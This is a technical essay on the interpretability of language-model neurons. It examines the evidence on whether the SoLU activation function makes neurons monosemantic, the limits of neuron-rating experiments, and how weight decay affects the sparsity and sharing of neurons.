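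These results make the training explanation plausible for SoLU, but SoLU differs from a plain softmax. Softmax outputs never exceed 1, while SoLU multiplies them by the pre-activations and can produce much larger values, so small outputs may be less of a problem. The softmax model with LayerNorm also fell behind the ReLU model again in layers with 3,072 or more neurons, whereas Elhage and colleagues saw no such gap in their largest models.

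The translation study doesn't rule out superposition either. Its LayerNorm comes after the output matrix instead of before it, but still cancels the softmax denominator, so spread-out patterns could regain their strength in that model too.

The larger penalty in bigger models doesn't show whether small outputs or superposition is the cause. Larger models usually have wider layers, where SoLU's outputs are smaller, so we would expect the penalty to grow with size if small outputs were the problem. Superposition could also explain the growth if larger models depend more on features that share neurons.

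LayerNorm seems to have repaired something specific to SoLU, because the general benefit it gives GeLU models in the same position looks too small to explain the improvement. Shleifer and colleagues measured that benefit at about 0.016 nats. If a 5% difference in model size changes the loss by about 0.01 nats, as in the main comparison, then a model 30–50% smaller has a loss about 0.07 to 0.14 nats higher, which is more than four times the benefit they measured. This comparison is rough because the models and datasets differ.

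Replacing the LayerNorm with a single learned multiplier for each layer could help separate the two remaining explanations. The multiplier would scale up all of a layer's SoLU outputs by the same factor, whereas LayerNorm amplifies a token's vector more when SoLU has suppressed it. If performance recovered fully, the problem was probably the general size of the outputs. If it didn't, the recovery seen with LayerNorm would depend on rescaling each token separately, as the two-tier hypothesis requires. That still wouldn't prove superposition, because rescaling each token might also make training more stable.

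### Stitching GeLU and SoLU models together

Two models can predict text equally well while representing it differently in their intermediate layers. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences by stitching models together, joining the early layers of one to the later layers of another and measuring the combined model's loss. The increase in loss is called the stitching penalty, and a large one means the later layers cannot make good use of the early layers' output.

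The study used GeLU and SoLU models with three layers (9.4 million parameters) and four layers (13 million parameters). Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind SoLU, had trained these models. Brown and colleagues placed a small connecting layer between the two halves. This layer could apply a matrix, an offset and a LayerNorm to the residual stream. They trained it for 2,000 steps and left both models unchanged.

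Brown and colleagues found a higher loss when they fed the output of a SoLU model's early layers into a GeLU model's later layers than when they did the reverse. This held at every layer they tried, in both sizes of model. They suggest that GeLU models may form representations with strictly more useful information for predicting text, and conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. They compare the result with earlier experiments on stitching image models of different widths.

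They also stitched each model to itself. In principle this should add no penalty, because the connecting layer only has to pass the residual stream through unchanged. But training the connecting layer isn't perfect, so the self-stitched models show how much of the penalty comes from that step. Both mixed combinations had higher penalties than GeLU stitched to itself, which suggests that imperfect training doesn't fully explain their penalties.

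However, SoLU stitched to itself had a lower penalty than GeLU stitched to itself. SoLU models may be easier to stitch, which could account for part of the asymmetry. The combination that did better, GeLU into SoLU, uses SoLU's later layers. Subtracting the self-stitching penalty of the model that supplies the later layers narrows the gap between the two orders.

Reduced capacity would fit the idea that SoLU limits superposition, since a model with less superposition can represent fewer features. But the study didn't examine features or individual neurons. The connecting layer can also make only simple changes to the residual stream, so SoLU's early layers might contain just as much information as GeLU's, but in a form that GeLU's later layers can't easily use.

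The study compared one GeLU model and one SoLU model at each depth, so chance differences between training runs could have contributed to the result. Brown and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold for larger models, which they say have qualitatively different features. Their biggest model was close in size to the smallest model Elhage and colleagues trained, and nearly 4,000 times smaller than the largest.

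## Whether SoLU neurons are easier to interpret

SoLU is meant to make individual neurons easier for people to understand, but stitching doesn't show whether it does. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rated neurons from SoLU and GeLU models without knowing which model each neuron came from. In all but the largest model, they could quickly find a meaning for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of GeLU neurons. However, they looked only at text that activated each neuron strongly, and they later lost confidence in this method.

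### The rating experiment

Ideally, an interpretable neuron's activations would reliably match some property of the text that a person can describe. Checking this thoroughly takes a long time, as it did for the curve-detecting neurons in image classifiers. Elhage and colleagues wanted to compare hundreds of neurons, so they instead measured whether a person could find a plausible meaning for each one within a minute or two.

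They used models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size, they took 60 random neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the GeLU baseline, or 600 across all five sizes. They took another 60 from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, to see how much of any improvement came from the LayerNorm.

For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron was highly active. Shades of red showed how active the neuron was on each token. The rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The category could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase relating to music. For SoLU models, the raters saw the activations before the LayerNorm.

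Three of the paper's authors, Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, rated the neurons. Because they had an interest in SoLU's success, they shuffled the neurons and hid which model each one came from.

In the four smaller sizes, they marked about 35% of GeLU neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% for GeLU and 42% for SoLU. The model with only the LayerNorm was about halfway between the baseline and the SoLU model, so the LayerNorm may provide some of the benefit by itself.

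One rater saw a larger difference than the other two, giving about 20% for GeLU and 60% for SoLU, while the others gave about 40% and 60%. When the three discussed this afterward, they thought this rater had applied a stricter standard and been less willing to ignore small activations.

### How much of the difference could be chance

Sixty neurons is a small sample, so some of these gaps could come from the luck of the draw. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of neurons marked interpretable in two samples of n neurons each, the standard error of the gap between them is

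√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Researchers usually consider a gap of more than about two standard errors unlikely to be due to chance. The table applies the formula to the published percentages, taking 47.5% as the halfway point for the LayerNorm-only model.

| Comparison | Neurons per group | Gap in percentage points | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU and GeLU, one smaller size | 60 | 25 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
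| SoLU and GeLU, four smaller sizes together | 240 | 25 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| SoLU and GeLU, 64 layers | 60 | 9 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| LayerNorm only and GeLU, 16 layers | 60 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 1.4 |

The gap in the smaller models is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the 64-layer models, SoLU might have no effect or might help as much as in the smaller ones. The LayerNorm-only result is also too imprecise to show whether the LayerNorm accounts for half of the improvement or none of it.

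Elhage and colleagues describe a sharp drop in SoLU's benefit at around 50 billion parameters, the size of the 64-layer models. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the benefit shrank by 16 points with a standard error of about 10. The SoLU models' score fell from 60% to 42%, a drop of about 2.5 standard errors, so something probably did change. But this is only one model, and its score stands out partly because it was the lowest of the five.

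The researchers suggest that neurons in larger models may still be interpretable but represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in a minute or two. However, the GeLU models' score hardly changed. If this explanation were right, one would expect their score to fall too, unless the GeLU neurons that passed mostly had very simple meanings. The researchers also mention the possibility that something about training deeper models weakens SoLU's effect.

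These calculations only account for the choice of neurons. Elhage and colleagues compared one SoLU model with one GeLU model at each size, so differences between training runs could also affect the result, although finding a similar gap at four sizes makes this less of a concern. The result might also depend on other features of their models, which, for example, processed longer passages than GPT-3 and were trained on a larger proportion of books.

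### What the neurons responded to

The researchers also explored the SoLU models informally. In the one-layer model, they found a neuron that seems to activate precisely on base64 text. Other neurons respond to text in capital letters, or to a number followed by a comma, as in "4,000".

A one-layer model allows a second check on these readings. When a neuron has activation a, it adds a · w to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's column of the output matrix W₂. The model then multiplies the residual stream by a matrix U to get a score for every next token, so the neuron adds a · Uw to these scores. LayerNorm complicates this by rescaling the vectors, but Uw still shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. In deeper models, later layers can also respond to the neuron's output, so this calculation captures only part of its effect.

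For the base64 neuron, the calculation gave higher scores to tokens that mix capital and small letters in ways rarely seen in words, and lower scores to common English words. This makes sense, because the token after a piece of base64 is usually more base64. The calculation is better evidence than the top dataset examples alone, because it uses the neuron's weights and doesn't depend on which passages the researchers looked at. But the neuron could still activate weakly on unrelated text, where other neurons might cancel its effect on the output.

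In the larger models, neurons in early layers often combine tokens into meaningful units. One activates on the "ing" of "Trending", which the model receives as "Trend" and "ing". Three others respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English. Neurons in middle layers tend to be more abstract. For example, one responds to numbers only when they are counts of people. Neurons in late layers often help the model output a word that is split into several tokens. For example, one activates on "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next, as in "stragglers".

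Some features also seem to split as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for hexadecimal (a way of writing numbers with the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f), while a larger model has separate neurons for particular characters, such as "3" in hexadecimal. This makes it harder to say what counts as one feature, because the small model's neuron might represent a single feature or several related ones that the larger model represents separately.

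Elhage and colleagues say they had made almost no progress with early MLP layers in ordinary models, despite considerable effort, but easily understood many early neurons in SoLU models. This suggests that SoLU was useful in practice. However, they chose these examples informally and did not search GeLU models in the same way. They also say they would not defend most of their interpretations with much confidence.

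### Why strong activations can mislead

Top dataset examples can look coherent even when a neuron has no single meaning. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this with BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The questions from the website Quora that most activated one neuron were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described historical events and often began with a date, and the sentences from novels were about people taking things out of bags and pockets.

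The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two people judged each set, without knowing how a program had selected it. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, and others the top sentences for a random direction, which mixes all the neurons together. The rest contained random sentences.

Both of them found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Finding a pattern was therefore no evidence that the neuron itself was special. The neurons also averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text.

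Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction may come from the same cluster and share a theme. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different cluster in each collection.

The BERT study's percentages don't carry over directly to the SoLU experiment. Its "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not neurons in an MLP layer. It also used a looser standard, requiring only three matching sentences out of ten. The patterns it found for neurons covered 6.8 of the ten sentences on average, which would often fall short of the 80% rule. The SoLU raters also rejected about 65% of GeLU neurons, so not everything passes their test. But they did not rate random directions in the SoLU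 models. If those had scored as well as the neurons, the 60% figure would be little evidence that features line up with neurons.

Another limitation is that the raters saw only a small fraction of each neuron's activity. If a neuron is active on 1% of the tokens in a text of 100 million tokens, it is active a million times, but the raters see only the 20 strongest cases and any others in the same passages. They could miss a second feature if it only ever activates the neuron moderately.

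The rating rule can detect some polysemantic neurons but miss others. *NeuronScope* (2026), a proposal for explaining neurons automatically, treats a neuron's high-activation examples as a mixture of groups, one for each concept. A neuron fails the 80% rule if one concept accounts for 70% of its strongest activations and an unrelated one for the rest, but it passes if the split is 90% to 10%, even though its strongest activations alone include two unrelated concepts.

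The raters also had no systematic way to find text that matched a neuron's apparent meaning but did not activate it. For example, a neuron that seems to respond to music might respond only to jazz reviews. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the raters would have missed this unless the same passage happened to contain other mentions of music.

SoLU may also make a neuron look cleaner without changing which features activate it. For example, a neuron might have a pre-activation of 4 on tokens with feature A and 2 on tokens with feature B. With GeLU, its activation is about twice as strong for A as for B. In a SoLU layer of 3,072 neurons, it is about 15 times as strong if the other neurons' pre-activations are zero. If tokens were shaded red in proportion to the activation, feature B would be obvious with GeLU and almost invisible with SoLU.

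This could explain why the stricter rater saw a larger difference. A rater who counts small activations against a neuron will reject more GeLU neurons, because SoLU makes many small activations too faint to notice. The faintness could also have weakened the blinding, if the raters learned to recognise the cleaner-looking passages.

### The researchers' later view

In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about their measure. Top dataset examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it is strongly active. The researchers had hoped that neurons that passed this test would also tend to be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least when researchers deliberately try to make the strong activations monosemantic.

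The qualification matters because a measure can work well for ordinary models but fail for models designed to do well on it. In a GeLU model, clean strong activations might be a fair sign that the weak ones are clean too. SoLU acts on the relationship between strong and weak activations, so it could make the strong ones cleaner without improving the weak ones. One reason to suspect this is that weak activations reappear after the LayerNorm.

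The researchers still think top examples can be informative, because they may reveal a feature that the neuron represents more strongly than others. But they say the measure is probably not a good guide for choosing architectures if the goal is monosemantic models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, they later examined the full range of activations instead.

The rating experiment supports only the claim that people could more often find a quick explanation for a SoLU neuron's strongest activations. Later papers often describe the result more strongly. For example, Barez and colleagues write that competition between neurons makes monosemantic neurons more common.

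### Open SoLU models and Neuron to Graph

Neel Nanda later trained and released a series of smaller SoLU models, which let researchers outside Anthropic study SoLU neurons. One of them, the one-layer *SoLU 1L512W C4 Code*, had 23,007 downloads in one month in 2026, although this doesn't show how many people used it or what they used it for.

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested an automatic way of describing neurons on one of these models, which had six layers of 3,072 neurons each. For each neuron, they took the 20 passages that activated it most, then used ten to build a description and the other ten to test it.

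Their program finds the token in each passage on which the neuron is most active, then removes as much of the earlier text as it can while keeping at least half of that activation. Next, it replaces the remaining tokens one at a time to see which affect the activation, and uses a second language model to suggest alternatives that might also activate the neuron. Finally, it combines the results into a graph. One graph describes a neuron that activates on "except" after any of several specific words.

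The graph can then predict where the neuron will be active in the test passages. Foote and colleagues counted a neuron as active when it reached at least half of its maximum. They measured precision, the share of predicted activations that were correct, and recall, the share of actual activations that the graph predicted. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

The graphs worked best in the first layer, with an average precision of 0.67, recall of 0.84 and F1 of 0.68. By the last layer, precision had fallen to 0.38, recall to 0.68 and F1 to 0.37. A simple list of the tokens that had activated each neuron did worse throughout, with an F1 of 0.53 in the first layer and 0.27 in the last.

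Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to later neurons responding to more abstract ideas, which many different words can express. Their graphs match exact tokens, so a graph would describe such a neuron badly even if the neuron had only one meaning. A low score therefore doesn't show that a neuron is polysemantic. A high score isn't proof of monosemanticity either, because the test passages were also among the neuron's top 20 and the method ignored activations below half the maximum.

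They found that SoLU models still have polysemantic neurons. One neuron's graph split into three unconnected parts, one for a Dutch phrase, one for a Swedish phrase, and one for English phrases like "a fun, over the top". These phrases were among those that activated the neuron most strongly, so in this case the top examples showed all three meanings.

They also found 60 pairs of neurons with very similar graphs, including one pair in different layers whose graphs were identical. They suggest that superposition might spread a feature over several neurons, or that dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, might lead the model to keep copies. SoLU makes neurons compete only within a layer, so it doesn't directly discourage copies in different layers.

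The study did not include a GeLU model, so it can't show whether SoLU makes neurons easier to describe. Foote and colleagues chose a SoLU model because they believed earlier work had already established that it does. They say their method also works on models with more common activation functions, though perhaps less well. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) is therefore mistaken when it says the method works only on SoLU models.

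### Automated explanation scores

A larger project at OpenAI found some support for the general idea that activation functions affect interpretability. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in a set of class notes, *Automated Interpretability*.

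GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short explanation. A second copy is given only this explanation and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect prediction scores 1. The researchers calculated some scores on random text and others on a mix of random and strongly activating passages. Including random text makes this a broader test than the SoLU ratings.

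OpenAI reported that most explanations scored poorly, although more than 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Scores were lower for larger models.

OpenAI's summary says that training models with different activation functions improved the scores, but it doesn't name the functions, give the size of the improvement, or say whether the models became worse at predicting text. The study's credits mention a "sparse activation function" that Gabriel Goh suggested, but don't describe it. The result shows that SoLU is probably not the only activation function that can improve a measure of interpretability, but not how SoLU would have scored.

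A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron represents fewer features. For example, the earlier neuron has a pre-activation of 4 for feature A and 2 for feature B. If each feature occurs on its own on 1% of tokens and the neuron's pre-activation is zero on all others, an explanation that describes A perfectly but misses B scores about 0.90 with GeLU. With SoLU, in a layer of 3,072 neurons where the others have pre-activations of zero, it scores above 0.99. The neuron responds to both features in either case, but SoLU makes its response to B so weak that missing it barely affects the correlation.

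### The lack of a retest

Searches for work from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of the SoLU ratings in language models. The closest study found, *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025), added SoLU to small image-recognition networks to reduce interference between features. It placed SoLU just before a block's output joins the residual stream, whereas Elhage and colleagues put it inside the MLP layer. Even a clear result from that study would be weak evidence about whether people can interpret SoLU neurons in a language model.

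A small retest would take fairly little work, because Nanda trained GeLU and SoLU versions of his smallest models from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order. Raters with no connection to SoLU could look at examples from the whole range of each neuron's activations, both before and after the LayerNorm. They could also rate random directions to check whether coherent themes are particular to neurons. A retest on models this small would not settle whether SoLU makes neurons easier to interpret at 50 billion parameters, where the original result was weakest.

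## How weight decay could switch neurons off

Weight decay acts on the weights, not on the activation function as SoLU does, so any effect on neuron activity is indirect. A neuron affects the model only through its input and output weights together, and penalising both can shrink a weak ReLU neuron's weights towards zero. This can happen even though an L2 penalty pulls on each weight in proportion to its size, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks.

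### Rebalancing a neuron's weights

Write w for a neuron's input weights, including its bias, and v for its output weights. If the layer's input is x, a ReLU neuron contributes v · ReLU(w·x) to the residual stream. Doubling the input to ReLU doubles its output, as long as the multiplier is positive. Multiplying w by 2 and dividing v by 2 therefore leaves the contribution exactly as it was. But it does change the L2 penalty, which is λ times

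½(‖w‖² + ‖v‖²)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the lengths are 4 and 1, this comes to 8.5. Halving w and doubling v gives lengths of 2 and 2, which cost only 4, and the neuron still does the same thing.

No other rescaling does better. For lengths a and b, the cost can be rewritten as

½(a² + b²) = ab + ½(a − b)²

Rescaling does not change the product ab, and the last term is zero only when the lengths are equal. At a minimum of the loss plus the penalty, each neuron therefore adds ‖w‖‖v‖ to the penalty, which is a natural measure of the neuron's strength.

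*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) used this argument to prove that, in a network with one ReLU layer and one output, an L2 penalty on all the weights is equivalent to an L1 penalty on the output weights, with each neuron's input weight vector limited to a length of 1. An L1 penalty penalizes the absolute size of each weight instead of its square. If the network has several outputs, the penalty for each neuron is the length of its vector of output weights. *Path-SGD* (2015) applies a similar idea to deeper networks, scoring a network by the lowest value of a related norm across all its rescaled versions.

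Ordinary training can do the rebalancing by itself. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, with an L2 penalty on every weight and bias. They showed that the difference ‖v‖² − ‖w‖² shrinks exponentially, at a rate set only by λ. The loss changes both squared lengths equally, so it doesn't affect their difference.

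### Why weak neurons disappear

An L1 penalty can make zero the best value for a neuron's strength. Suppose a neuron of strength s lowers the loss by gs − ½s², where g is its usefulness per unit of strength when it is very weak. With an L1 penalty of λs, the best strength is g − λ, or zero if g is no larger than λ. With an L2 penalty of ½λs², the best strength is g/(1 + λ), which is above zero whenever g is. For λ = 0.1, a useful neuron with g = 1 gets a strength of about 0.9 under either penalty, but a weak neuron with g = 0.05 gets zero under L1 and about 0.045 under L2.

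*PathProx* (2022) points out that this sparsity is easy to miss in the original penalty, which contains only squares. The paper compares the sum of products with the group lasso, a standard penalty that removes whole groups of weights at once. Here each group consists of one neuron's input and output weights.

An L2 penalty pulls less on weights as they shrink, but it can still switch a neuron off because the gradient from the loss shrinks too. If v is short, changing w barely affects the output, so the gradient on w is small. For a weak neuron whose w and v have equal lengths, the loss makes both lengths grow at a rate of g times their current size, while the penalty makes them shrink at a rate of λ times their current size. If g is less than λ, both lengths decay exponentially toward zero, and the neuron becomes negligible.

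In the simplest case, a neuron is inactive on every training example, so it gets no gradient from the loss. Weight decay then shrinks its strength exponentially without changing the direction of its input weights.

Removing some neurons doesn't necessarily make the others activate less often. If a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias shrink by the same factor, its pre-activation keeps the same sign on every token, so the neuron is active on the same tokens. The result can differ if the bias is exempt from decay. For example, a neuron with a bias of −1 activates when the rest of its pre-activation exceeds 1. If its input weights are halved, the input must be twice as strong to activate it. *Weight Sparsity Complements Activity Sparsity in Neuromorphic Language Models* (Mukherji, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) reports a trade-off between weight regularisation and sparse activations in a recurrent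 network whose units have learned thresholds.

### Why many neurons may remain

The L1 penalty is the same for one neuron of strength 2 and two identical neurons of strength 1. Both versions compute the same function, so merging the copies lowers neither the loss nor the penalty.

Neurons that aren't copies can also cost the same as a single neuron. Take a network with one input x, and compare these two functions:

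f(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

The two versions give the same output except on inputs between 0 and 1. If weight decay doesn't apply to biases, both have a penalty of 2. So if the training set has no inputs in that range, neither the training loss nor the penalty favors the version with one neuron.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues explain this in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) by working out the lowest penalty for any given function of one input. Apart from a correction that depends on the slopes at the two ends, this penalty equals the total amount by which the function's slope changes. One sharp bend therefore adds the same penalty as several gentler bends in the same direction that add up to the same change in slope. They trained networks with 20 and 100 neurons to fit the same ten points, and the two networks learned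 different functions with the same, lowest possible penalty.

Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, proved that at least one optimal solution is sparse, with no more neurons than there are training examples, though it may also include a simple linear term. They note that solutions that are not sparse may be equally good. The bound also barely constrains a language model, which typically trains on far more tokens than it has neurons.

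Xu and colleagues also point out that the existence of a sparse solution doesn't show that training will find it. They trained a network of 200 neurons on four points from a function that needs only two neurons. The network fitted the points within about 450 passes through the data, while the neurons' input weights still pointed in many directions. The neurons' strengths then fell until about pass 16,000. By pass 80,000, the surviving neurons had formed two groups, and the input weights within each group pointed in nearly the same direction.

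Xu and colleagues call this grouping of neurons condensation. The penalty keeps the weights slightly too small to fit the data perfectly, which leaves a small error. Neurons then turn towards the directions that best reduce this error, and only finitely many such directions exist. Neurons that share a direction behave like a single neuron, so the network is effectively much narrower. A researcher would still see many active neurons, but those in the same group would have the same meaning. This experiment used one input, which is far simpler than the input to a transformer's MLP layer.

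### Rotation and the neuron axes

The effects of weight decay described so far change how many distinct neurons the layer uses. They don't necessarily make those neurons monosemantic, because the penalty is not inherently lower when features line up with neurons.

This is because rotation doesn't change a vector's length. Suppose two neurons have input weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), so each reads one of two features. Rotating the hidden vector by 45 degrees could change these weights to about (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41), so both neurons read both features. The sum of squares is 8 in both cases. An L1 penalty on the individual weights would distinguish them, because the absolute values add up to 4 before the rotation and 5.66 after it.

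In a network without activation functions, rotating the hidden vector and reversing the rotation in the output matrix would leave both the output and the L2 penalty unchanged. Weight decay would still affect how many directions the network uses. Neyshabur and colleagues note that the lowest L2 penalty in such a network equals the trace norm of the two matrices' product, which is the sum of the product's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its main directions). Minimising the trace norm tends to produce matrices that use few directions, whether or not these lie along neurons.

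ReLU breaks this symmetry, so any preference for neurons comes from how the nonlinearity affects the loss and the weights needed to achieve that loss, not from the penalty itself.

### One shared neuron or two dedicated neurons

A simple example shows when the L2 penalty favours separate neurons. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular input directions of length 1, and each should make the layer add a particular vector of length 1 to the residual stream. If each feature has its own neuron, each neuron has a strength of 1 and the total penalty is 2.

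A shared neuron that responds equally to A and B has input weights of length √2. If A and B require the same output, its output weights need a length of only 1, so the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. If the two outputs are perpendicular, the neuron needs output weights of length √2 to produce both at full strength, and the penalty is 2. More generally, if the angle between the two outputs is φ, the penalty is 2/√(1 + cos φ).

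| Angle between the two outputs | Penalty, two dedicated neurons | Penalty, one shared neuron | Size of the shared neuron's error when one feature appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 60° | 2 | 1.63 | 0.58 |
| 90° | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 120° | 2 | 2.83 | 1.73 |

At 90 degrees, weight decay penalises shared and dedicated neurons equally, so only the loss favours dedicated neurons. It does so because the shared neuron adds B's output whenever A appears, and other neurons would have to cancel it.

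At 0 degrees, the shared neuron has a lower weight decay penalty and makes no error, even if A and B occur together. For example, if A and B are two unrelated contexts that both make the word "the" more likely to come next, weight decay would favour a neuron that responds to both. A person reading that neuron's top examples would probably call it polysemantic, though one could argue that the model treats the two contexts as a single feature.

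Sharing can also preserve features that are too weak to keep their own neurons. Suppose λ is 0.1 and two features each have a usefulness g of 0.08. A neuron dedicated to either feature shrinks away, because 0.08 is less than 0.1. If both features need the same output, a shared neuron has a combined usefulness of 0.16, while its penalty rises only to √2 × 0.1, or about 0.14, so it remains. Rare features are most likely to depend on sharing, because they contribute little to the average loss. In this example, stronger weight decay leaves fewer neurons but makes a remaining neuron more polysemantic.

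### GeLU, gated units and AdamW

Most of this theory assumes ReLU and an L2 penalty, so it applies less directly to models that use GeLU or gated units, or that are trained with AdamW. Parhi and Nowak say the link between weight decay and the product of lengths is intrinsically tied to ReLU, and suggest that other activation functions may need different penalties.

GeLU lacks ReLU's exact scaling symmetry. With the approximation x · sigmoid(1.7x), a pre-activation of 1 gives an activation of 0.85. Doubling the input weights and halving the output weights raises the neuron's contribution from 0.85 to 0.97 times the original output weights, so rebalancing affects the loss. The symmetry nearly holds for large positive pre-activations, where GeLU is close to ReLU.

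It also nearly returns for very small pre-activations, where GeLU is close to x/2, so 0.1 becomes 0.054 and −0.1 becomes −0.046. Decay can therefore leave a GeLU neuron weakly active on almost every token and nearly linear, which weakens the nonlinearity that distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions.

By contrast, the L2 penalty does discourage copies when the activation function is superlinear. With the square of ReLU, for example, doubling the input weights quadruples the activation. If a neuron's strength is now defined as ‖w‖²‖v‖, its lowest L2 penalty is proportional to its strength to the power of 2/3. Two half-strength copies therefore have a total penalty about 26% higher than one full-strength neuron.

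In a gated unit, a second set of input weights u produces a number that multiplies the activation. Scaling u up and the output weights v down by the same factor leaves the unit's output unchanged, so weight decay can balance their lengths. The weights inside the activation function can't be rescaled this way unless the function is ReLU or something similar.

The comparison between shared and dedicated neurons depends less on the activation function. If all the neurons use the same input and output scales, a shared neuron for two features with the same output has the same squared input length as two dedicated neurons combined, but half their squared output length. With GeLU, the shared neuron therefore still has a smaller weight decay penalty, and it gives the same output as the dedicated neurons whenever only one of the features is present.

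The analysis is different for AdamW, which shrinks weights directly instead of adding an L2 penalty to the loss. A neuron that gets no gradient still shrinks, and at a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, each of its weights would halve about every 23,000 steps. But if a neuron gets gradients, Adam rescales them separately for each weight, so updates from the loss can change ‖v‖² − ‖w‖², and the simple threshold at g = λ no longer applies.

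This rescaling may protect rare features. Suppose a weight's gradient is G on 1% of steps and zero on the rest. Its average gradient is 0.01G, but the square root of its average squared gradient is 0.1G. Adam divides the first by something close to the second, so the average step is about 10% of what it would be if the gradient were G on every step. In plain gradient descent, it would be only 1%. AdamW might therefore keep some weakly useful neurons that an L2 penalty with plain gradient descent would remove.

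### LayerNorm and the weights that matter

Transformers usually apply a LayerNorm or a similar operation to the residual stream before each MLP layer. Its learned gains scale the inputs to W₁, and any learned offsets shift them. Doubling the gains and offsets and halving W₁ leaves the pre-activations unchanged. If the gains and offsets are exempt from decay, as they are in many training setups, training can reduce the penalty on W₁ without weakening any neuron.

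The SoLU models have an extra LayerNorm after the activation function. In a ReLU layer with this LayerNorm, multiplying all of W₁ and its biases by the same positive number does not change the output if ε is negligible, so decay can shrink the whole input matrix without increasing the loss. The relative sizes of the neurons still matter, so decay might still remove individual neurons, but the product of w and v no longer gives the decay penalty.

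*Demystifying Batch Normalization in ReLU Networks* (2021) analyses a related case. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron separately, using its values across many examples, so the length of that neuron's input weights cancels out. The penalty then rebalances the output weight against the learned gain and offset that follow the normalisation. A LayerNorm rescales all the neurons together, so the result doesn't apply directly, but it shows that normalisation can move the penalty's effect from one set of weights to another.

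### How weight decay could weaken SoLU

A derivation from SoLU's formula suggests that weight decay on the input weights weakens the competition SoLU creates between neurons, even though weight decay and SoLU could each reduce the number of active neurons. This is a prediction that the sources discussed here do not test.

SoLU's competition depends on the differences between pre-activations. Suppose that decay multiplies all of them by a factor α below 1. The ratio between the outputs of neurons i and j becomes

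(xᵢ / xⱼ) · e^(α(xᵢ − xⱼ))

As α approaches zero, the exponential approaches 1, so every neuron gets an almost equal share of the softmax. The table shows the effect on two of the earlier examples. The middle column uses (4, 1, 4, 1), and the last column gives the length of the output for (4, 0, 0, 0) divided by the length for (2, 2, 2, 2).

| α | Ratio of the larger outputs to the smaller ones | Advantage of a concentrated feature over a spread-out one |
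|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 3.79 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 2.84 |
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 1.90 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 1.33 |
| approaching 0 | 4 | 1 |

At α = 0.25, SoLU still strengthens the larger pre-activations, but much less. In the limit as α approaches 0, SoLU only divides every pre-activation by the number of neurons, so concentrating a feature on one neuron brings no advantage.

The extra LayerNorm makes this easier, because it removes one source of resistance. Without it, smaller pre-activations make the layer's output smaller, and W₂ would have to grow to compensate. With it, the overall size doesn't matter. Elhage and colleagues showed that the softmax denominator cancels, and the factor of α in front of each pre-activation cancels in the same way:

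LN(SoLU(αx)) = LN(x · exp(αx)) → LN(x) as α → 0

The layer would then be linear apart from the LayerNorm. Neurons would no longer suppress one another, and there would be almost no reason left for features to line up with individual neurons.

Training is unlikely to go that far. An MLP layer that is almost linear can compute much less, so the loss should rise and push the pre-activations apart again. They would settle where any further change would raise the loss by more than it lowered the penalty. In the translation models that Shen and colleagues trained with a plain softmax, a tiny share of neurons held most of the activation, which suggests that training can keep a softmax sharp. But their study compared activation functions, not amounts of weight decay.

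The model may also be able to avoid the conflict. In a wide layer, a SoLU neuron keeps much of its value only if its pre-activation is large or the other neurons' pre-activations are well below zero. Decay on W₁ discourages large pre-activations, but negative biases can still push the other neurons' pre-activations down if biases are exempt from decay. Larger gains in the LayerNorm before the MLP layer could also restore the pre-activations while W₁ stays small.

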